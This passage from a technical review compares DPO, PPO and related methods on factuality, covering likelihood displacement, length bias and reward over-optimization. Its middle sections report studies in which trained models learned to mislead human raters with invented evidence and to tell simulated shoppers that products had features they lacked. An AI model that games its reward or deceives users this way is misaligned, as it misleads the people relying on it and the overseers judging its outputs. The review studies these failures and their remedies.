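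Newer variants are not necessarily safer. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GRPO raised the model's score from 31% to 58%. With GSPO and CISPO, two variants that treat the probability ratio differently, the score was 40% and 5% respectively after one pass through the data. Li gave all the methods similar settings, which may have suited GSPO and CISPO badly.

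### DPO at different model sizes

In Li's comparison, the ranking of DPO and related methods also changed with model size. Of the five methods Li tested at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SFT ranked first with the smaller model and last with the larger one, while SimPO went from last to first. DPO beat SFT only with the larger model.

Much of this reversal may come from formatting. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led SFT by 85.8% to 76.4% under a strict grader that required answers in a set format. Li reports that a more flexible grader lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raised SFT's by 3.9, which would leave them at about 81% and 80%.

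DPO's scores also varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 at 3 billion, although the second figure comes from only two runs. Li found that a bug in PyTorch, the software used for training, had silently made runs with different seeds identical. The same bug may have made methods in other studies look more consistent than they are.

### How DPO can make the chosen answer less likely

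The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can improve even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found that it can happen even with a single prompt and one-word answers, and that the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning.

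A simplified model shows how. Suppose a model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and part of its internal state is a number for how negative the answer should be. Raising this number by 1 adds 2 to the score of "Never", adds 1 to "No" and subtracts 1 from "Yes". An answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If a preference pair favors "No" over "Never", and training can change only this number, then training lowers it, because "Never" is the more negative of the two:

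| Number lowered by | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | DPO loss with β at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 51% | 41% | 8% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.31 |

The loss improves at each step while the model switches to the answer that nobody preferred. Razin and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless, as when Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", moved nearly all the probability of "Yes" to variants such as "yes".

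For longer answers, the researchers scored how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. They grouped the pairs by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost the most probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. The effect was not predicted by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested earlier.

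They then used DPO to make two models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote its own pairs of answers, and a judge preferred refusals. Refusal rates instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely and apparently made other refusals less likely too. On-policy data therefore does not prevent displacement if the two answers are too alike.

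Some fall in the probability of chosen answers is normal, though. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often use SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so moving away from the SFT model usually makes those answers less probable on average. In their experiments, win rates first rose as these probabilities fell, and only later declined. But the fall tends to continue once it starts. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.6% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

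*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that displacement is more likely to do harm in math, because few answers are correct. Programming is similar, and Xu and colleagues' most dramatic result comes from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. For each problem, a model wrote 1,000 programs, and up to ten that passed the public tests were then run on hidden tests. CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless fragments.

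The comparison didn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because DPO's pairs were programs supplied with the dataset, while PPO learned from the model's own programs. But iterative DPO reached only 3.2%. On introductory APPS problems, where it used mostly the model's own programs, it scored 34.2%, still below SFT. Displacement may have contributed to these low scores, since correct and incorrect programs for the same problem can be very similar. The failure isn't inevitable, because Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO matched GRPO on math in 2025.

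### Why answers get longer

DPO's implicit reward adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 100-token answer gains 2 and a 200-token answer gains 4. If raters tend to choose longer answers, a general shift toward the style of long answers widens the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers in many pairs at once, so the model learns to write at length whether or not the extra text helps.

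Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models' answers kept getting longer during training after they had stopped getting better. In their own tests, length explained more of the implicit reward in small models and in models that a higher β kept closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity to change relies on simple features such as length.

PPO has the same problem because its reward model can learn the same bias. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, PPO's answers were about 12% longer than DPO's. *RLHF roundup*, in the newsletter Interconnects, described a set of PPO models from 2024 as "extremely yappy", even though they scored well on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length.

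### Over-optimization

A reward model only approximates what raters want. Training a policy to raise its scores also pushes it toward answers that the reward model overrates, and beyond some point the answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

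The true reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and its data. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back where it started at about 55.

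Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, much as ending training early would, but did not improve the true reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in win rates. They trained models of three sizes with seven values of β, and Gao's formula fitted the results well. Models trained with a low β, which lets them move far from the reference model, often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained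 with it showed little or none.

They attribute this to the comparisons leaving the probabilities of most answers undetermined, which Xu and colleagues' theorem also relies on. Contradictory labels leave the probabilities even less determined. If one rater prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A, a policy that gives each a 50% chance has the lowest possible loss, but a policy that gives nearly all the probability to an answer C that nobody rated can also have that loss.

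### How well the remedies work

For RLHF, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reviews several ways to make reward models harder to exploit. One estimates how closely a new answer resembles those in the reward model's training data and lowers the reward for unfamiliar answers. Others merge several models or separate out features that the policy is likely to exploit. The paper argues that most such methods still let the policy exploit weaknesses during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, recommends checking the final model with new human judgments and adversarial prompts, because a high reward-model score is not enough. These checks can show a developer which checkpoint to keep, but they won't prevent over-optimization.

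For DPO, the most direct remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers also kept refusal rates from falling, but they rose less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a similar SFT term with a length-normalized form of DPO. The model still got worse at some tasks outside its training target, even though the chosen answers largely kept their probability.

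A modified loss can also work, at least for keeping the probabilities of chosen answers from falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tested SquaredPO, a loss that strengthens the pull toward the reference model for any chosen answer that is losing probability. Among these answers, the share that kept losing probability dropped from 99.6% to 4.2%.

Raising the probability of the chosen answer doesn't guarantee that a model will give better answers. Li compared DPO with 19 alternative losses, including several meant to keep that probability from falling, and none did significantly better on GSM8K. ORPO came closest, scoring 4.1 points higher than DPO. Li ran each loss only five times and applied a strict correction for multiple tests, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

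*PVminerLLM2* (2026) trained models to extract structured information from what patients say, using preference pairs whose two answers were nearly identical. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 77% after SFT but only 70% after DPO. Two standard fixes for DPO also scored below SFT. DPO-Positive, which penalizes a fall in the chosen answer's probability, scored 72%, and IPO scored 54% despite its good record on over-optimization. The paper's own method scored 81%, so preference training could still improve on SFT.

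### Routes to fabrication

Displacement is more dangerous than a collapse into random tokens because the text can stay fluent, so readers may mistake false statements for fact. If a developer trains a model to prefer "I don't know where she died" to "I'm not sure where she died", training could shift probability from abstaining to naming a city, because both answers are abstentions, much as most of Razin and colleagues' pairs were two refusals. If the model doesn't know the city, it will probably name the wrong one. This is an inference from their result on harmful requests, but developers can guard against it with little computation, since computing the similarity scores takes one pass over the dataset.

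*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* suggests two more ways training can go wrong. After training on the answer to one question, a model may reuse phrases or facts from it when answering another, for example by giving Lovelace's birthplace as that of a different mathematician. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about why fine-tuning strengthens some fabrications. It also describes a "squeezing effect" in long DPO runs, where lowering the probability of an already improbable answer shifts probability toward the answer that was already most likely. If that answer is false and the dataset never rejects it, training can reinforce it.

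Longer answers contain more fabrications even if factual precision stays the same. At 80% precision, a biography with 10 claims has 2 false ones, and one with 20 claims has 4. Precision may also drop, because the extra claims have to go beyond the facts the model reproduces most reliably.

Over-optimization leads to fabrication when the reward model scores confident or detailed claims too highly because it can't check them. The policy then gets a higher reward for inventing a date than for leaving it out, and further training reinforces this behavior. Fact-based rewards remove that incentive, but a policy can exploit them in other ways, and some runs end with the model refusing nearly everything.

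## What ordinary preference data does to truthfulness

A model can learn to fabricate even when training works as intended, because raters sometimes prefer the false answer. In an example from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, a rater comparing answers about Australia's capital may choose a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", over the single word "Canberra". Raters who don't know the capital must judge mostly by how the answers are written, and the label records only their choice.

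Both RLHF and DPO pass this preference on to the model, and they can greatly amplify it. Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers a polished answer saying that Ada Lovelace died in Paris to a plain one saying London. The Bradley-Terry model turns that share into a reward gap of log(*p*/(1−*p*)), so the best policy has

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{Paris})}{\pi^*(\text{London})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{Paris})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{London})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

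If 60% of raters choose Paris and the reference model gives Paris 0.5 and London 0.3, training raises the ratio of Paris to London from 1.7 to 3.75 with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio rises to about 96, so a narrow majority for the false answer becomes near certainty. RLHF and DPO share this optimum, so switching from one to the other does not help. A higher β would help, but it weakens everything else training is supposed to teach.

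The same formula also turns a 60% preference for the true answer into near certainty. Ordinary preference data therefore helps or harms truthfulness depending on whether raters tend to prefer the true answer when a model's answers disagree about a fact.

### Raters who cannot see the evidence

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PPO makes a model more correct or only more convincing. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a story, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In one version, the reward model was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and in another, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. A second model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the researchers had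 found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before PPO | Wrong outputs approved after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
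| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The story model invented evidence both before and after PPO, but the evidence it invented afterward was more persuasive. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a reader cited them as a reason to believe the answer. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct outputs, correctness improved and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than they had after ordinary training. Both kinds of training used PPO, so the difference probably came from the reward.

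In a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged how far these results apply to normal RLHF. They examined the original code and found that it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score arguments only on how they sounded.

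Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories for both models, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had ended at about 50%, no better than guessing.

They then went back to giving the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story, but kept the other changes. Accuracy again stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The full stories therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning step may have been enough to stop the reward hacking. The article's summary attributes both the low accuracy and the reward hacking to the missing text, which this test does not support. The critique also includes new training runs for only one of the three setups and no repeat of the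 human study.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check a long source. This accurately describes some preference data, though a developer would normally try to give the policy the text it has to answer questions about. The original percentages are probably a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they are more useful as a warning about tasks where the grader has no evidence. A reward model that scores biographies without looking anything up has much the same problem.

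### Satisfied users and false claims

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the policy, like the rater, often lacked the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the model has the facts and the rater does not. An assistant in a simulated shop could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 preference pairs for training. In one condition it judged the conversations as soon as they ended, and in the other it first found out whether the product it had bought met its requirements.

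Each outcome scored 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and up to 1 if it had the feature, with the full point for the cheapest suitable product. Training with PPO on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but left them worse off, and the average score eventually fell below zero. When customers gave ratings after the outcome, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

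DPO gave no protection. For a study with 200 people, the researchers trained two Llama-3-8B models with DPO, changing only when the ratings were given:

| DPO trained on | Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | Satisfaction afterward | Average benefit | Regretted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

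At the end of the conversation, people could hardly tell the two models apart. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest model.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then examined what the assistants trained on immediate ratings claimed. In each of 1,200 scenarios, they told the assistant that one product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. The table gives the share of replies in which Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature.

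| What the assistant knew | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model was right more often when the truth was good news, because it had learned to answer yes. But averaged over the three conditions, the share of replies that matched the information the assistant had fell from about 71% to 44%.

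The researchers also asked the model a multiple-choice question about each feature and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. They compared its beliefs with its claims using an index that is 0 when the two correlate perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, so it had mostly stopped reporting what it knew. Teaching it more facts would not fix this kind of error. Answer probabilities are only a rough measure of what a model believes, but the two-thirds of replies that contradicted information in the prompt are hard to explain by ignorance.

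These rates come from a shop setting in which an honest answer often disappoints the customer, and the training data came only from that setting. The effect was much weaker elsewhere. The share of replies with unverified claims rose by 55.6 points in the shop but by only 9.4 points on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant. In *RLHS*, training on immediate ratings lowered Llama-3-8B's average score on a general set of hallucination tests only from 0.44 to 0.43 (higher is better), while training on ratings given after the outcome raised it to 0.50.

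### F-DPO and corrected labels

If bad labels cause the problem, correcting them should reduce it. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, from January 2026, tests this with a method called F-DPO. The researchers started with about 80,000 preference pairs labeled by people and AI models, and had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a model write false versions of true answers, then balanced the types of pairs to get a dataset of 45,000.

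F-DPO changes DPO in two ways. When the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true, it swaps the labels. It then adds a margin to every pair with a true chosen answer and a false rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here *m* is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, divided by β, so it grows as training moves the model toward the chosen answer. Δ*h* is 1 if only the chosen answer is true and 0 if both are true or both are false. λ is 100 in the main experiments.

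Such a large margin has a simple effect on the gradient. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight is σ(−β*m*). With the margin, it is σ(β(λ − *m*)). With β at 0.1, the two compare as follows:

| *m* | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight with a margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

In F-DPO, a pair with one true and one false answer starts with twice its usual weight and keeps nearly all of that weight long after ordinary DPO would have reduced it. The maximum weight is 1, which helps explain why the researchers expect little benefit from penalties above 100. The method also gives up a safeguard on these pairs, since Rafailov and colleagues found that text could degenerate when they removed DPO's weighting. F-DPO's models did not produce degenerate text, perhaps because the other pairs kept their normal weights.

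GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, and the hallucination rate is the share that scored below 5.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
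| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. The increases for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B are doubtful, because their average factuality scores also rose slightly. All the rates are multiples of 0.002, which suggests a test of 500 answers. If so, Qwen2.5-14B's increase comes to four answers. The other three increases are larger, and those models' average scores fell.

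F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO every time. The paper also describes the improvement over the starting models as consistent, but Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 0.098 to 0.116.

The best evidence about the labels comes from runs that swapped them so that no pair favored a false answer over a true one, and left the rest of DPO unchanged. The hallucination rate fell in all five models tested this way. Qwen2-7B's rate fell from 0.238 with ordinary DPO to 0.176, just below its rate before DPO, so swapping the labels removed most of the harm from ordinary DPO.

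Using the margin without swapping labels worked even better in four of the five. The researchers take this as a sign that the margin is robust to bad labels. One possible reason is that when the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true, Δ*h* is −1 in the formula, so the pair's weight starts at about 0.00005 and the pair has almost no effect on training. If the code follows the formula, this run was as much a test of removing bad labels as of the margin.

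About 10,000 of the pairs contained two false answers. Removing these pairs lowered the rate in two models and raised it in three, whereas Xu and colleagues had improved safety by removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain for several reasons. GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so a model that learned GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would get credit for repeating them. However, its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, and F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The balancing step may have given ordinary DPO more pairs with a false chosen answer than normal preference data contains, which would exaggerate its harm. The researchers also describe F-DPO's answers as more cautious and concise, so some of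 the improvement may come from saying less. They tested no reinforcement learning method, and PPO with a reward model trained on the corrected labels might have improved as much.

### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

Ordinary preference data did better in an older experiment. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues took Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had been through SFT but not preference training, and used DPO to train it separately on each of 14 datasets, two of which were versions of UltraFeedback. The model scored 56.6 on TruthfulQA before DPO and between 54.7 and 69.3 afterward. Twelve of the 14 datasets raised the score.

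The choice of starting model may explain much of the contrast with the F-DPO results. The F-DPO models were finished chat models that had usually already been through preference training, so another round on worse data could easily undo some of it, while Tülu 2 had more to gain. A model can also learn to avoid TruthfulQA's misconceptions without getting better at dates and birthplaces. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the paper uses to measure factual knowledge, all 14 models scored within about a point of one another. Preference training had changed which answers the model gave but had added little knowledge.

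The researchers then trained on five of the datasets with both DPO and PPO, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's average disadvantage of 2.5 points on truthfulness conceals large differences:

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.2 | 54.2 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Users' votes | 58.5 | 55.8 | −2.7 |
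| HH-RLHF | Human raters | 60.0 | 58.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | AI models | 68.1 | 60.1 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | AI models | 69.3 | 71.5 | +2.2 |

Without Nectar, the average disadvantage would be 1.1 points. PPO did better on UltraFeedback, the best dataset overall and the one in the paper's recommended recipe. A developer who followed that recipe using PPO would have got the most truthful model in the table.

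The choice of data made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. Moving from StackExchange to UltraFeedback added 13.1 points with DPO and 17.3 with PPO, while changing the algorithm never moved the score by more than 8. The amount of data mattered too. DPO scored 67.4 with 500,000 StackExchange pairs, but slightly below the starting model with 60,908. UltraFeedback's raters scored several qualities of each answer separately. Training on the average of those scores gave 69.3, while training on a single overall score gave 67.6.

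Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's score on math problems from 53 to 58, but had little or no effect on the other tests. A larger reward model may predict raters' choices more accurately, but that does not help when the choices are flawed.

Popular preferences can differ widely from what a developer wants, as the Chatbot Arena votes show. DPO on the 2023 votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and DPO on the 2024 votes cut it to 58.1. PPO on the 2023 votes cut it less, to 79.4. The researchers suggest that the site's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

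### A later comparison and the effect of length

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2026), Janiak, Moska and colleagues compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They trained on general instructions combined with pairs of safe and unsafe answers, then tested the models on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. They also trained Qwen2, but not with PPO, so only the LLaMA results compare RLHF with DPO.

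Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. These are the results on AlpacaEval's prompts, and on a set of harder, multi-step instructions:

| Training | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, harder instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 66.9% | 85.8% | 31.9% |
| DPO | 66.2% | 85.0% | 25.6% |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 81.1% | 44.1% |
| SFT only | 60.5% | 75.8% | 48.7% |
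| PPO | 58.9% | 75.4% | 56.1% |

KTO and DPO look clearly more factual than PPO, but the factuality ranking is the reverse of the conciseness ranking, except that its top two are swapped. The paper defines factuality as both accuracy and completeness, so a longer answer can win by covering more, even if it contains more false claims.

The judge's instructions may have made this worse. They include a sample rating of an answer about the origin of the word "dish". The answer falsely claims that the word once meant "grass" and invents a history of people eating it. The sample marks the answer down for conciseness but rates it above a shorter reference answer for factuality. It therefore rewards an elaborate falsehood, which is also a problem in ordinary preference data.

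The paper's tables also show different results for PPO when the models answer with less randomness. In one table, PPO scores 58.9% for factuality on AlpacaEval and 58.4% for conciseness. In another, it scores 65.7% and 17.1%, which would make its factuality score equal to KTO's. If the second set of scores comes from a wordier PPO model, it is further evidence that the judge rewarded length.

People agreed with the judge on factuality 77.6% of the time, only about 15 points more than the 62.5% expected if both had accepted three quarters of the answers at random. The answers in that check also came from four models other than the ones being compared.

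For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers instead used a classifier that detects claims the original post does not support. This is closer to a test for fabrication, and completeness does not raise the score. All four methods scored between 80.5% and 81.2%, with DPO less than a point above PPO. DPO's advantage over PPO in factuality therefore almost disappeared on the only test that checked answers against a source.

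The safety results are more reliable, since people agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on whether an answer was harmful. On one set of harmful requests, the SFT model gave harmful answers to 58.1%, DPO to 11.0%, PPO to 17.9% and KTO to 28.6%. On another, DPO and PPO were both below 3%, while KTO was at 34.3%. DPO did much better here than in Xu and colleagues' first SafeRLHF run, possibly because Janiak and colleagues kept only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, as Xu and colleagues eventually did. With Qwen2, however, KTO did better than DPO, giving harmful answers to 16.9% of the first set compared with DPO's 42.4%.

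PPO had a lower average for truthfulness than DPO in both comparisons, but one result depends heavily on Nectar and the other on a judge that favored long answers, so they don't establish that either algorithm is more truthful on ordinary preference data. The effect of the feedback is easier to establish, because several experiments changed it while keeping the algorithm the same. DPO produced more honest shop assistants when raters knew the outcome, and fewer hallucinations when no label favored a false answer over a true one.

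## Training against fact checks with DPO and with online reinforcement learning

If raters sometimes prefer a well-written fabrication, a developer can replace them with a program that checks the claims. Researchers first did this with DPO, partly because fact checking was too slow to run inside a training loop.

### The first factuality pairs

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs without human labels. Llama-1-7B generated ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. An automatic check scored every response, and in each pair of responses to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one became the chosen response. Ten biographies make 45 pairs and six answers make 15, so each task yielded about 13,000 pairs.

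"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" tested both FActScore, with Wikipedia as its source, and a check that needed no source. For the second check, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The claim's truth score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. This works as long as the model's correct answers are consistent and its invented ones vary. It can't catch a false answer that the model gives consistently. If a model named Paris 19 times out of 20 as the place where Lovelace died, that claim would score 0.95.

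DPO with FActScore pairs gave an error rate 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Llama-2-chat was trained with RLHF, so the paper presents this as an improvement on RLHF. But Llama-2-chat learned from human preferences about general conversation, while the new models trained on fact scores for the same two kinds of prompts as the test, so the result is better evidence about the training signal than about the algorithm. The comparison with the SFT model is more informative. DPO with FActScore pairs increased the number of correct statements and reduced the number of incorrect ones on both tasks, which no other method in the paper did.

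Some of the preference labels were probably wrong. Tian and colleagues used every pair with unequal scores, however small the gap, so a small scoring error could reverse a label. Min and colleagues reported an error below 2% for automated FActScore, but that is the error in a model's average score, where mistakes on individual answers partly cancel out.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on more accurate answers could make it much less accurate. They trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies, using examples it had written either on its own or with access to retrieved documents. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per biography.

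| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| No training, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

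In the last row, every chosen answer came from better information. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model learned to state things it did not know. The pairs may have made this easy, because a policy without documents can lower the DPO loss by copying the style of a writer who has them, including its use of names and dates.

Lin and colleagues then applied the lesson to Llama 2 70B and general instructions. The model first sorted instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For the factual ones, SFT used the pretrained model's own answers instead of human-written ones, and DPO received extra pairs ranked by factual precision. This raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points over ordinary SFT and DPO. The win rate against the ordinary version was 51.2%, practically a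 tie. Lin and colleagues used DPO as a stand-in for reinforcement learning and did not run PPO.

DPO has a related problem with facts to which the model assigns very low probability. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach facts to base models during continued pretraining, because they considered online reinforcement learning too inefficient for so many facts. The chosen answer was the true one, and the rejected answer was a false one to which the model assigned high probability. DPO alone raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of Wikidata facts from 20.7% to 33.8%, but lowered it from 13.1% to 9.7% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They explain that when the true answer starts out very improbable, DPO tends to make the false answer less likely without making the true one more likely. Adding ordinary next-token training on the true answers brought accuracy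 to 46.2% on the Wikidata facts and 37.7% on PopQA. Next-token training without DPO reached 37.4% and 30.0%, so DPO did help when next-token training was also making the true answers more likely.

### One model trained both ways

By 2025 a faster version of VeriScore had made online training practical. In a paper published that August and revised in July 2026, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the same model with both DPO and online reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether a model could learn to reason in a way that reduced fabrication, since the reasoning models of early 2025 fabricated more than their non-reasoning counterparts. For example, DeepSeek-R1's factual precision across six benchmarks of long answers was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

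Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned through SFT to reason before answering. It then went through either DPO, on pairs ranked by factual precision, or GRPO. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answer was better than the starting model's. These are averages over the six benchmarks:

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
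| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO each had higher precision on three of the six benchmarks. GRPO produced more supported claims and had a higher win rate on all six.

The GRPO model's unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while its supported claims rose, so its precision did not come from giving less information. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model named a founder, gave an exact founding date in 1738, described a riot in which 13 patients died and listed the philosopher W. V. Quine as a staff psychiatrist. After training, the model gave the founding year as 1736, included the street address and named no founder.

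### What the reward pays for

If an answer makes *T* checkable claims and the evidence supports *F* of them, its reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The added 1 also keeps the shortest answers from getting the highest score, because a single true claim earns only 0.5, while 30 true claims out of 30 earn 0.97.

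The second term pays for detail. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before.

The third, which the paper calls relevance, is 1 if the starting model judges the answer better than its own answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise.

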